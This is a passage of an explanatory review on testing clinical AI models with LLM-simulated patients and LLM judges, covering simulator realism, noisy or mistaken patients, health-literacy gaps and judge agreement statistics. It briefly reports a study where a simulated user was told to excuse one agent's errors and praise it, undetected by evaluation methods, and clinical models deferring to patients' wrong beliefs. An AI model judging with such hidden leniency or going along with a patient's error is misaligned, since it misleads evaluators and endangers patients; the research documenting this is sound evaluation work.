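In one pair of conversations, a person and GPT-4o each played the same customer, who wants to return an air purifier. The agent asks for his name, his ZIP code and, if he has it, the order number. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the name and ZIP code in full sentences and said he didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished the task in three turns, while the person took eight. Overall, 29.0% of the people's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was also about three times as likely to include a "please", "thanks" or "sorry". When things went wrong, people sometimes complained that the situation was ridiculous, while simulators tended to politely suggest trying something else.

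The team combined six measures of behavior, task success and feedback into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Better instructions didn't easily close the gap. In a small test, the team told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

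The people were also acting from a script and may have misread details that a real customer would know, so part of the agent's lower success rate with them may come from the role-play. A lower success rate also doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. The agent succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate people or play characters than it did with people, but the team attributes this to the models' difficulty in following the task instructions.

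Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to clinical conversations, so the 14-point gap should not be used to adjust a clinical model's score. The cause of the gap probably carries over, because the same general-purpose models play the patients in most medical frameworks, and Cook's physicians noticed much the same habits. The effect could be larger in medicine, because an airline agent needs a reservation number and will ask for it, whereas a clinical model may never ask about supermarket painkillers. It could also be smaller with a design such as SAPS, which strictly controls what the patient reveals.

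### Students who interviewed both

Medical schools can compare simulated and human patients on the same cases, but the scores then measure students rather than clinical models. In a randomized crossover trial, Yanagita (2026) had 48 fifth-year students at Chiba University Hospital in Japan interview patients played by GPT-4o and by a physician. Each student did a depression case and an appendicitis case with both. Two specialists scored the interviews using items from the Mini-Clinical Evaluation Exercise (Mini-CEX), a short form for rating a trainee's encounter with a patient. The mean total score was 22.7 with GPT-4o and 23.9 with the physician. Students scored higher with the physician on history-taking and overall competence.

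The students typed to GPT-4o but spoke to the physician, so the trial can't separate the effect of the patient from that of the medium, and its result may not be evidence against the idea that simulated patients are easy. Typing is slower than talking, and a chat log contains no nods or tone of voice for a rater to credit. The students reported about the same rapport with both patients and said they had engaged more actively in history-taking with GPT-4o.

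In the small crossover study *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents*, 20 students interviewed both a simulated patient and trained human volunteers through the same text interface, which hid who was answering. The students gave the simulated patient 4.32 out of 5 for keeping to the script and the volunteers 4.08. They also rated the simulated patient higher for emotional realism, at 4.37 against 3.74, according to the systematic review *GenAI-Supported Virtual Patients in Health Care Education*.

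It is a little surprising that a model seemed more emotionally real than a person. The volunteers had no medical background and may have typed flat answers, whereas a simulated patient's replies express fear explicitly. Students have also met fewer patients than the physicians in Cook's study. Other evaluations suggest the opposite. *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different* (2026) describes a recurring "empathy gap", in which learners find simulated patients fluent but different to relate to.

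### Which way the error runs

A cooperative, articulate simulated patient usually raises the clinical model's score, both by volunteering facts and by readily accepting advice. If the patient agrees at once to go to hospital, the transcript doesn't show how the model would respond to someone who wanted to wait until Monday.

*The Dialogue That Heals* tested this in medicine by making a simulated patient more realistic in stages, with GPT-4o mini as the clinical model. Restricting what the patient disclosed markedly reduced the share of relevant information the model collected, and adding varied wording and irrelevant remarks reduced it further. Diagnostic accuracy also fell at each stage. But the model's scores for coherence, clarity and empathy rose when the patient became harder to follow, possibly because an unclear or emotional patient prompts a model to pay attention to feelings. An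 easy patient can therefore inflate a model's diagnostic score and lower its empathy score.

An unrealistic patient can also make a model look less accurate than it is. In *The Average Patient*, an AI interviewer judged how severe each simulated patient's depression was. It chose the right severity band for 42–61% of the patients given real symptom profiles, but for only 20–26% of those given only a severity level. Those patients overstated their symptoms, so a patient labeled as mildly depressed described more severe depression, and the interviewer was marked wrong when its rating matched that description.

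The same patients also had almost all of the symptoms, so an interviewer that recorded every symptom as present, without listening, would have done as well on them as a careful one. With the real profiles, the careful interviewer recorded 96–98% of the symptoms correctly and the other about 81%.

### Can simulated patients still rank models?

Someone choosing between clinical models may not mind inflated scores, as long as the best model still comes first. This is the best defense of simulated patients, and some evidence from outside medicine supports it. *GAUGE* (2026) tested 25 AI agents on practical tasks and changed the model simulating the user from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5.4. It reports a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two orderings of the agents, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Among the top eleven agents, which were close in ability, the correlation was only 0.51.

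An agent's score can depend on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), switching the simulated customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 changed the same agent's success rate by nearly nine percentage points. Agents may well keep the same ranking despite such shifts. But two simulators can produce the same ranking because they share the same faults, so a matching ranking doesn't show that real people would produce it too.

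An easy patient doesn't change how models rank if it helps them all equally, but there is reason to doubt that it does. In the invented scores for the bus driver, the model that asked too little got 44% with a reticent patient and 100% with a talkative one. Suppose a second model asks about everything that matters but explains itself a little less clearly, earning marks of 3, 4 and 4, or 89%, with either patient. It beats the first model with the reticent patient but loses to it with the talkative one, unless a careful judge marks the first model down for the questions it never asked.

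To settle the question, researchers would need to test the same clinical models with simulated patients and with people, then compare the two rankings. The customer-service study doesn't allow this comparison because its human participants met only one agent. The test would need more than two models, including some close in ability, because buyers have to choose between models like these. Ideally, the people would be patients with their own complaints, randomly assigned to the models. An Oxford trial has at least compared simulated users with members of the public on medical scenarios. Zhou and colleagues suggest a less demanding check, in which people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and researchers report whether the ranking holds.

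Realistic behavior doesn't guarantee that a simulator will rank models correctly. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested six simulators on 351 real sessions between people and AI agents, covering tasks such as building web apps and editing design files. The simulator that best reproduced a reference ranking of the agents was not the one that behaved most like the original users. The team also instructed a simulated user to excuse one agent's errors and praise its work. This changed the agents' ranks, but none of four existing methods for evaluating simulators detected it. Similarly, a simulated patient that is more lenient with one clinical model than another could seem realistic and still produce the wrong ranking.

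## How do models cope with patients who are vague, mistaken or hard to follow?

When simulated patients are too easy to interview, evaluators can make them difficult on purpose. This kind of stress test runs a clinical model through the same case twice, changing only how the patient communicates, so the drop in the model's score shows how much it relied on clear answers. For example, the bus driver might say in one run that he takes apixaban for an irregular heartbeat, and in the other that he takes "some pill for my heart". A good interviewer can still identify the drug after the second answer by asking him to read the name off the box.

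The hard part of simulating a confused patient is keeping the facts of the case fixed, because the language model playing the patient may invent symptoms and mislead the clinical model.

### Adding noise to the patient

The *VeriSim* team (April 2026) dealt with this by adding a fact check. Its simulated patients can be difficult in six ways, which the team calls noise:

- Memory: is vague about dates and mixes up events.
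- Health literacy: uses everyday words, such as "sugar" for diabetes.
- Emotional state: exaggerates symptoms and expects the worst.
- Communication style: rambles and changes the subject.
- Social and cultural barriers: hides things like drinking until the doctor asks sympathetically.
- Cognitive processing: insists on a diagnosis found online.

Each type has five levels, from 0 for an ideal patient to 4 for an extreme one. With memory noise at level 2, the patient says things like "maybe a few weeks ago". At level 4, the patient can't put events in order.

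Before the clinical model sees a reply, a checking step splits it into separate medical claims and looks up each one in an index built from the Unified Medical Language System, a large thesaurus of medical terms. The patient's own conditions and medicines are marked in the index. If the patient takes metoprolol for high blood pressure, "my blood pressure pill" passes but "my diabetes pill" fails. The simulator gets two chances to rewrite a failed reply. If both rewrites fail, it gives a stock answer, such as saying it is unsure and asking for another question. The check also confirms that anything the patient leaves out fits the assigned noise.

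The check works fairly well. The rate of invented content was 24.2% with no check, 17.8% with a prompt-only check, and 6.7% with the full version. On 200 claims that two clinicians had labeled, the check caught 71 of 79 fabrications and wrongly rejected 5 of 121 true statements.

For the main experiment, the team used 300 cases, some synthetic and some from real emergency visits. Each patient had two types of noise at levels 1 to 3. The seven clinical models date from 2023 and 2024:

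| Clinical model | Medical training | Ideal patient | Noisy patient | Loss (points) | Extra turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | No | 84.5% | 69.2% | 15.3 | 34.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 82.1% | 65.5% | 16.6 | 35.3% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Yes | 79.2% | 63.1% | 16.1 | 36.0% |
| Meditron-70B | Yes | 78.4% | 62.8% | 15.6 | 35.2% |
| BioMistral-7B | Yes | 64.2% | 41.8% | 22.4 | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 61.8% | 40.2% | 21.6 | 48.8% |
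| Mistral-7B | No | 58.0% | 33.5% | 24.5 | 55.1% |

All seven models had longer conversations with the noisy patients but still diagnosed them less accurately. The small models lost the most accuracy. Medical training helped little, since the three medical models lost about as much accuracy as general models of the same size.

The team's analysis of the failures is more useful than the averages. In 43.6% of them, an irrelevant remark misled the model, as when a patient with pneumonia mentions a family trip and the model starts looking for a travel-related infection. In 38.2%, the model didn't clarify an everyday term such as "sugar problems". In the rest, it settled on a diagnosis too early, especially when the patient withheld information.

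The size of the losses depends heavily on the baseline, an ideal patient who is unrealistic. At level 0, the simulator's instructions are to give exact dates and times and to say "epigastric pain" instead of "stomach ache". Few real patients probably talk like that, so part of the 15 to 25 point loss comes from moving from textbook language to ordinary speech.

The noise also changed the facts slightly. In one printed example, the ideal patient reports a sharp, stabbing pain that began exactly three days ago. The noisy version says the pain is like something heavy and began "maybe last week", or the week before. The check accepts both because both describe chest pain spreading to the arm. But the difference would matter to a doctor, since heaviness points more strongly to the heart than stabbing does. Patients with social noise also withhold facts. The published losses combine all six types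 of noise, so they don't separate trouble with unclear speech from trouble with missing information.

A physician and a nurse rated 300 of the conversations. They found no invented symptoms or contradictions in 93.3%, and gave the simulated patients an average of about 4 out of 5 both for realism and for showing the assigned noise. The raters could see the noise profile, so the noise rating mainly confirms that the simulator followed its instructions.

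### A patient who is sure of the wrong diagnosis

A patient can also be clear but wrong. Suppose the bus driver believes he is run down after a cold, and he mentions his black stools but blames them on liquorice. The clinical model then has the crucial fact, but also a mistaken explanation that could lead it to ignore that fact.

*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) tested how models handle patients who believe a wrong explanation, using 1,273 MedQA questions. For each question, GPT-4o mini rated how tempting each wrong option would be as an explanation, then played a patient who believed the most tempting one. This patient stressed the facts that supported the belief and played down the others without leaving them out. A neutral patient presented the same case. After three rounds, the clinical model chose one of the four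 options. Both patients described the case in detail at the start, so the model needed little skill at finding facts, and scores with the neutral patient were within six points of scores on the written questions.

The team also tried three prompts meant to correct for the bias. One told the model to look out for biased input, one to consider all relevant medical aspects, and one to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions step by step. The last three columns show how many points each prompt added or removed with the biased patient:

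| Clinical model | Neutral patient | Biased patient | Loss (points) | Look for bias | Consider everything | Separate facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 | +2.2 | +4.8 | −2.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 | −2.5 | +3.7 | +2.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 | −2.5 | +2.5 | −7.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 | +0.5 | +5.5 | +2.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 | +7.8 | +4.6 | −5.9 |
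| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 | +1.8 | +4.3 | −2.5 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than guessing once the patient had a firm opinion. Only the prompt to consider everything helped all six models, and it recovered about half of the loss for the two strongest and much less for the others. Telling a model to separate facts from opinions made four of the six worse. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the warning about bias did little because a biased account is mixed with plausible symptoms. That seems right, since the man who blames liquorice, for example, isn't saying anything absurd.

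Between 46.7% and 81.0% of the models' errors matched the patient's belief. The team compares this with the one-third expected if errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options. That comparison overstates the patient's influence, because the patient's belief was always the most tempting wrong option and some models would have chosen it anyway. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that the models deferred to the patient's belief, since the cases were the same with both patients.

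Handing the transcript to a second model worked better than any prompt. When o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, read the conversation and gave the final answer, accuracy with biased patients rose by 9.7 to 38.7 points for five of the models and fell by 1.0 point for GPT-4o. Scores with neutral patients rose too, so much of the gain came from having a stronger model answer. Accuracy was still 5.5 to 14.8 points lower with biased patients than with neutral ones, whereas the difference was only 2.1 points when o1-mini held the whole conversation itself. When the interviewing model goes along with the patient, the transcript probably misleads the model that reads it.

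Developers have since replaced all of these models. The small loss for o1-mini gives some reason to hope that current reasoning models are less easily swayed by mistaken patients, but one model is weak evidence. Patients also don't always need a strong opinion to sway a model. *MTDiag* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health changed its recommendations when patients minimized their symptoms.

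### Health literacy and the choice of antidepressant

In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI* (2026), Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues tested a decision aid that interviews people with depression and recommends an antidepressant. Their simulator combines three profiles and tags each phrase with a numbered fact from the patient's record.

The medical profile comes from the health records of 58,446 people with major depression in All of Us, a large US research program. An algorithm starts with features that help to predict whether a person will stay on a given drug for at least ten weeks. Before adding a feature v to a profile that already contains s, it calculates a risk ratio:

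RR(s, v) = P(response | s and v) ÷ P(response | s)

The algorithm rejects v if the ratio is 0.67 or less, or more than 7, which is meant to exclude implausible or redundant combinations. It then adds a few features for variety. Each patient ends up with about eight features, compared with about 99 in a typical record.

The linguistic profile gives the patient one of three levels of health literacy, or a way of speaking typical of depression or severe health anxiety. When asked about medicines, a patient with limited health literacy might mention "my morning pill" for nerves, while a proficient one reports taking 20 milligrams of fluoxetine daily. The behavioral profile makes the patient cooperative, distracted or hostile.

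The team generated 500 conversations and had Claude Opus 4.6 check the medical concepts that the patients expressed. It judged 96.6% of 8,210 concepts accurate, 1.1% misrepresented and 2.3% absent from the profile. Distracted patients, who were the hardest to follow, also invented the most. With literacy held at the middle level, 10.0% of the concepts they expressed were absent from their profiles, compared with 0.4% for cooperative patients. The inventions were mostly minor symptoms and incidental medicines, but they included ibuprofen, which would be important in the bus driver's case.

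The human annotators and the judge model may have missed subtler errors. Both struggled to catch small substitutions that the team had planted, such as "prehypertension" for "hypertension".

The decision aid did much worse with patients who had limited literacy. It translates each thing the patient says into a standard medical concept and passes only its top choice to the part that recommends a drug. The top choice was right for 81.9% of concepts with patients of proficient literacy, 69.6% with the middle literacy group and 47.6% with the limited group. It was right for 62.0% with patients in the depressed style and 63.7% with those in the anxious style. The F1 score for the drug recommendations, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong and missed recommendations, was 0.73 for cooperative patients with proficient literacy and 0.48 for those with limited literacy.

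Shawon and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to ranking, because the right concept was often among the top 20 candidates. Their figures only partly support this. Across all patients, the top choice was wrong or missing for 34.1% of concepts. For more than half of those, the right concept wasn't in the top 20 either, so better ranking alone would leave most of the errors uncorrected.

The patients may not all have given the aid the same information. The team rightly treats "my morning pill for my nerves" and the full name and dose of a drug as two ways of describing the same clinical reality, but nobody could work out the drug from the first description. The fidelity check doesn't rule this out, because it accepts colloquial wording that keeps the core meaning. The gap probably shows that the aid didn't ask enough follow-up questions, which is still a serious fault in a tool designed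 to take a history. The team's first suggested improvement is to have it ask for clarification.

### Explaining instructions to different patients

*DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had 18 models explain 49 hospital discharge notes to patients played by GPT-4o mini. A judge model mostly gave higher marks for language, communication and teaching strategy when the patient had high health literacy, but marks for factual accuracy hardly changed. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the gap in marks between high- and low-literacy patients tended to grow with model size, although with so few models the overall correlation of 0.80 was not quite significant.

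Each patient also took a multiple-choice test on the conversation, with three options per question, so guessing would score about 33%. Patients taught by GPT-5-mini got 84.9% right. Those taught by the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose language scored 1.47 out of 5, still got 52.9% right. The patients evidently didn't need much of an explanation to do reasonably well.

The successor, *DischargeBench* (September 2026), asks six open questions instead. Before asking them, it removes the diagnosis and treatment from the simulated patient's prompt, so the answers have to come from the conversation. Half of its 320 cases have a patient with low health literacy, and the cases also vary in the patient's education, memory of past illness, and personality. GPT-5.5 did best of eight models, covering 70% of the required topics, weighted by importance, and its patients scored 0.72 out of 1 for comprehension.

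Patients' personalities made a large difference to how well they understood what they were told. With every model, distrustful patients had the lowest comprehension scores and anxious patients the second lowest. With GPT-5.5, neutral patients scored 0.80 and distrustful patients scored 0.53. With Llama 3.3 70B, they scored 0.55 and 0.29. Distrustful patients lost marks mostly because they couldn't restate their diagnosis.

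They may still have understood it. The simulated patient keeps its personality while answering the questions, and the distrustful one is told to challenge the clinician and to trust friends and online searches more, so it might be disputing the diagnosis. A patient told to forget major illnesses and current medicines could also do badly on the questions, however well the model had taught it.

Simulated patients with low literacy may have the opposite problem of being too easy. The explaining model was given each patient's education, literacy and personality in its prompt, which a real system would usually have to work out. GPT-5.4-mini still wrote at a US tenth-grade level, well above the sixth-to-eighth-grade target for patient education, yet its patients had the second-best comprehension. Llama 3.3 70B played the patients, and it can read tenth-grade prose whatever schooling its prompt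 describes. A person who struggles to read a prescription label might have understood much less.

### What an average hides

An average score depends as much on the mix of patients in the test as on the model. If Shawon and colleagues had used only proficient patients, they would have reported that the aid picked the right concept 81.9% of the time. *VeriSim* cites a 2003 survey in which 36% of US adults had limited health literacy. With that share of limited-literacy patients and the rest proficient, the average would have been about 70%, even though the aid would have been wrong more often than right for the patients with limited literacy. Shawon and colleagues point out that limited literacy is more common among people with severe depression, older people and those with less money or schooling, so the aid works worst for many of the people who most need help.

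Averages can also mislead someone choosing between models. In *DischargeBench*, GPT-5.5 beat the small Qwen3-4B by 0.72 to 0.55 on comprehension overall. But GPT-5.5 scored only 0.53 with distrustful patients, while Qwen3-4B scored at least 0.51 with every personality. A clinic whose patients have good reason to distrust hospitals would therefore gain little from choosing GPT-5.5. Qwen3-4B's scores varied little across personalities, but this is not much of an advantage, because it did only moderately well with all of them. The score of the worst-served group is usually a better guide to fairness than the size of the gap between groups.

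Diagnostic accuracy also differs between groups of patients. Mohamed and colleagues found that accuracy in MedRoundsQA varied systematically with the patient's education and fluency, and with how the case presented their occupation, though none of these should affect which disease the patient has.

Reporting scores by group requires more cases than most tests have. *DischargeBench* is fairly large, with 64 patients of each personality, but only about eleven of those 64 would be expected to have both low literacy and poor recall. People with several difficulties are likely to be the worst served. The benchmark also excludes anyone over 65, such as the bus driver, who is 66, and anyone with a recorded psychiatric or cognitive disorder.

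### Real difficulties or caricatures?

Real patients do have these difficulties. *MTDiag* cites research showing that patients routinely make errors of comprehension, recall and expression when they describe their history, and *VeriSim* links each type of noise to clinical studies. It is much less certain that the simulated difficulties resemble the real ones in strength, frequency or form.

The strength of the simulated patients' behaviour is easiest to doubt in the study of mistaken patients. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that their patient's bias is stronger and steadier than in many routine consultations, and that they may therefore overestimate the harm. Their patient never wavers, and also speaks of "a bulging disc impinging on a lumbar spinal nerve", which is oddly technical for someone with a naive self-diagnosis. Some MedQA questions don't ask for a diagnosis, so a few patients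 presumably had to hold firm opinions about something like a gene mutation.

Human checks don't rule out caricature in simulated patients, because a caricature is easy to recognize. Shawon and colleagues' annotators matched conversations to the assigned behavior almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98. Real patients would be harder to sort, because many cooperate at first, then drift off the subject, then get annoyed about the wait.

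The simulations also leave out some real difficulties. PatientSim's personas, for example, don't control how vaguely patients describe their current symptoms, a gap that the vaguer patient in *Think Like a Doctor* is meant to fill. The noisy patients in *VeriSim* often signal their uncertainty with phrases like "it's hard to remember exactly", which give the clinical model a cue to check that it wouldn't get from a patient who confidently gives the wrong week. One of the studies behind *VeriSim*'s memory noise found that patients sometimes recall events that never happened, but the fact check would reject such a reply from a simulated patient. Keeping the facts fixed makes the test fairer to the clinical model but removes one of the ways real patients mislead doctors.

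The errors could therefore run in either direction. Some evidence suggests that models have room to improve with patients like these. In Mohamed and colleagues' matched simulations, resident physicians were nearly twice as accurate as the models and needed fewer turns, so the simulated patients could be diagnosed. A similar comparison with *VeriSim*'s noisy patients would show how much of the 15-to-25-point loss a competent doctor would share. Shawon and colleagues plan a trial with real patients, which could show whether the 34-point gap between proficient and limited literacy holds outside the simulation.

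## Can a language model be trusted to do the scoring?

A judge model is usually reliable when it checks whether something specific happened in a conversation, such as whether the clinical model asked about allergies. It is much less reliable when it rates qualities such as empathy or realism, although physicians often disagree about those too. Most frameworks mix the two kinds of item, so how much to trust a score depends on which items it includes and whether anyone has compared the judge with physicians on those items.

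### How MedPI's judge reaches a score

MedPI needed at least 55 scores per conversation and over 390,000 in total, far more than a team of physicians could assign. Fajardo and colleagues had language models assign them in two stages.

The judge model first assesses a whole category, such as medication safety. It receives the transcript, a description of the category, and instructions to write a discussion among an imaginary committee of experts who may disagree sharply. The discussion cites passages from the transcript and gives evidence for and against the clinical model. A scorer model then reads the transcript and the discussion, which it treats as if people had held it, and scores each dimension in the category.

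In the bus driver's case, one imaginary expert might praise the clinical model for asking about regular medicines. Another might object that it moved on to his mood after he said "blood thinner". The scorer could then use that objection when marking the history-taking. If none of the experts raised the problem, the scorer would have to detect it without their help.

Weighing the evidence before choosing a number seems sensible, but the team doesn't report what the scores would have been without the discussion. It also didn't establish how well the judges agree with physicians on the 105 dimensions. The team calls the judges "calibrated" in the paper's abstract but describes their agreement with medical experts as unknown in the limitations section. All the judges came from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, as did one of the nine models under test. The team didn't measure how much the scores would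 change with judges from another family, a different prompt or a repeat run.

### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which the judge and a physician give the same verdict. It can look impressive when nearly every verdict is the same. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each gave out their usual proportion of passes at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose that a physician and a judge model each mark 100 transcripts on whether the clinical model recommended a safe disposition (the numbers are invented):

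| | Both pass | Only physician passes | Only judge passes | Both fail | Raw agreement | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most transcripts are safe | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Half are safe | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Judge passes everything | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 0 | 0.47 |

Raw agreement is 90% in every row. In the top row, each rater passes 90 of the 100 transcripts, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The judge in the bottom row misses all ten unsafe recommendations, and its kappa is 0.

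The last column shows a measure that HealthBench popularized, the average of the F1 score for passes and the F1 score for fails. As *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains, the two outcomes count equally, so a judge can't do well just by getting the more common verdict right.

Kappa can also be misleadingly low. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people gave identical scores on one measure 97% of the time, yet their kappa was −0.01. Nearly every conversation had earned the top score, so a few disagreements were enough to bring kappa close to zero. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) therefore reports another chance-corrected measure alongside kappa.

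Whether a judge model's kappa is good enough depends on how well physicians agree with one another. If two physicians reach a kappa of 0.5 on an item, a judge that reaches 0.5 with each of them is about as good as a third physician, but a judge at 0.6 is poor on an item where physicians reach 0.9. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median kappa of 0.78, with a range of 0.59 to 0.88, in ten studies that compared judge models with human experts. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how well the experts agreed on the same material.

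### HealthBench and its successors

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, 48,562 in total, and each criterion carries positive or negative points. The clinical model writes the next reply, and GPT-4.1 decides whether the reply meets each criterion. GPT-4.1's decisions had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians' decisions, which *EvidenceAgentBench* describes as close to the physicians' agreement with each other.

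*MeditronFO* (2026) repeated the comparison with a newer judge, Gemma 4 31B, on 29,511 verdicts from 3,671 conversations. Two to five physicians had given each verdict. Gemma scored 0.698, and the physicians scored 0.672 when compared with one another.

Both judges therefore did about as well as an extra physician would. This is partly because one physician's verdict didn't predict another's very reliably, given that tossing a coin would give a macro-F1 of about 0.5. The comparison also covers only replies to fixed conversations, so it doesn't show whether a judge can read a long interview and notice a question the clinical model should have asked but didn't.

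A comparison of current judges comes from Japan. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to the Japanese health system. Two physicians judged a model's reply to each one, and a group that included physicians settled their disagreements. The team then tested nine judge settings against 997 of the final verdicts. These are some of the results:

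| Judge | Macro-F1 | Kappa | Average error in a conversation's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.851 | 0.70 | −4.6 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | 0.70 | −8.7 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.847 | 0.70 | −13.0 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B, medium reasoning | 0.825 | 0.65 | −8.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reasoning | 0.824 | 0.65 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | 0.59 | −21.9 points |
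| One physician against the other | 0.756 | 0.51 | |

The best judges were probably about as good as one physician, not clearly better. Every judge has a higher score than the physicians in the table, but the bottom row compares two physicians with each other, while the other rows compare a judge with a settled verdict, which is steadier than one physician's. Against the settled verdicts, the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, though they had an advantage because those verdicts started from their own. On 52 of the original English conversations, the judges scored 0.667 to 0.674, lower than the physicians' 0.728.

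The last column matters more to leaderboard readers. All the judges were stricter than the physicians, but by very different amounts, so the same replies would score about 17 points lower with GPT-6.1-Sol than with Qwen3.8-27B. A more capable model isn't necessarily a better judge. A fixed correction can't make two judges comparable, because the gap between them can vary with the criteria. In *MeditronFO*, Gemma marked 6.4 points lower than GPT-4.1 on one part of HealthBench, but was more lenient on the criteria written for individual conversations.

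A score can also be wrong because the judge correctly applied a faulty rubric. In one HealthBench conversation, a breastfeeding mother who takes an antidepressant asks how to feel less groggy. Hisada and colleagues found that a reply suggesting she skip a dose could lose 10 points under one criterion and gain 7 under another. In a different conversation, a criterion awards 10 points for "incorrectly" stating that an unknown herbal mix can't definitely cure migraines, which is correct. Another criterion is cut off and reads only "Uses heavily technical terms like." Reviewers traced problems in roughly 2% of the criteria they checked to faults in the original benchmark, so the effect on an average score is likely to be small, but improving the judge would not remove it.

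### Checkable items and matters of judgement

In *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, Nolan and Burke (2026) tested judge models on whole consultations. In 12 encounters, third-year medical students saw an actor playing a patient with chest pain. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and a physician each marked 74 items as present or absent in each transcript. Of these items, 55 covered the history, such as medicines and allergies, and 19 covered what the student then told the patient about the diagnosis and the plan.

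| | History items (kappa) | Presentation items (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o and physician | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and physician | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The models were very good at recording what the student had asked. They were less reliable on the presentation items, where a rater has to decide whether a vague remark counts as an explanation. On average, the physician found 13 of the 19 presentation items present and each model found 14, but these totals don't show how often they disagreed about which ones.

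Only one physician rated the encounters, so the study could not measure agreement between physicians. Two physicians might also have reached only 0.6 on the presentation items. All 12 students saw the same case, and human students' consultations may be easier or harder to score than a clinical model's long, tidy messages. On the presentation items, the two models agreed with each other somewhat more than with the physician. This could be chance in so small a study, or the models could share scoring habits that the physician lacked.

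Other studies show the same contrast. CRAFT-MD's grader, which only had to match diagnoses, agreed with experts on 93% of them. In *When Patients Cut In* (2026), which tests how clinical models handle interruptions, a judge matched the annotators on 59 of 60 trials when checking for a target question, and on 58 of 60 when checking whether the model had given the required information. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), language models judged replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Their combined verdicts agreed with the human consensus at a kappa of 0.97 on whether a reply failed to refer the user for help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished, presumably by adding to the user's delusion.

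Ratings on a scale are harder still. The closest measure of empathy in *DischargeBench* is responsiveness, which includes how well the clinical model handles the patient's emotions. Two physicians' rankings of the conversations correlated at 0.50 on responsiveness, and the judge's correlated with theirs at 0.21. For clarity, the correlation between the physicians was about zero, partly because one gave the top mark in 42 of 45 cases. Only 20 conversations had ratings from both physicians, so these figures are imprecise. They can't show that the judge is worse than a physician, but they give little reason to trust a small difference in empathy or clarity between two models.

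Whether a claim is harmful is partly a matter of fact and partly a matter of judgement. DischargeBench's judge checks each claim that the clinical model makes, and three physicians reviewed a sample. A majority confirmed 17 of the 35 claims that the judge had called harmful. Where they disagreed with the judge, they often saw the same flaw but didn't consider it dangerous. They also found harm in 4 of 30 claims that the judge had called appropriate. DischargeBench concludes that the judge raises false alarms more often than it misses harm. That is true of this sample, but the sample deliberately included many flagged claims. If the judge flagged only 50 claims in 1,000, the same error rates would produce about 26 false alarms and more than 120 missed harmful claims. The miss rate is based on only four claims, so the real number could be far lower or higher, but the sample doesn't support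 much confidence in the claims that the judge passes.

A judge can also do well on the main outcome and miss a rarer one completely. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) used three judge models to decide whether a clinical model had given in to a patient in a simulated emergency consultation. Their majority verdict on 95 conversations agreed with each of two clinicians at a kappa of about 0.94 or higher, as good as the clinicians' agreement with each other. One clinician also marked 5% of the conversations as avoidance, and the other marked 11%, a category separate from giving in and appropriate refusal. The judges never used that category and labeled every conversation in which the model hadn't given in as an appropriate refusal, so a model that avoided the question was scored as if it had refused appropriately.

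### When judges prefer the wrong patient

Judge models also rate the simulated patients. In the PatientHub paper, Sabour and colleagues warn that judges' fidelity scores can align only weakly with expert ratings, or even run in the opposite direction. The three studies they cite support this warning to different degrees.

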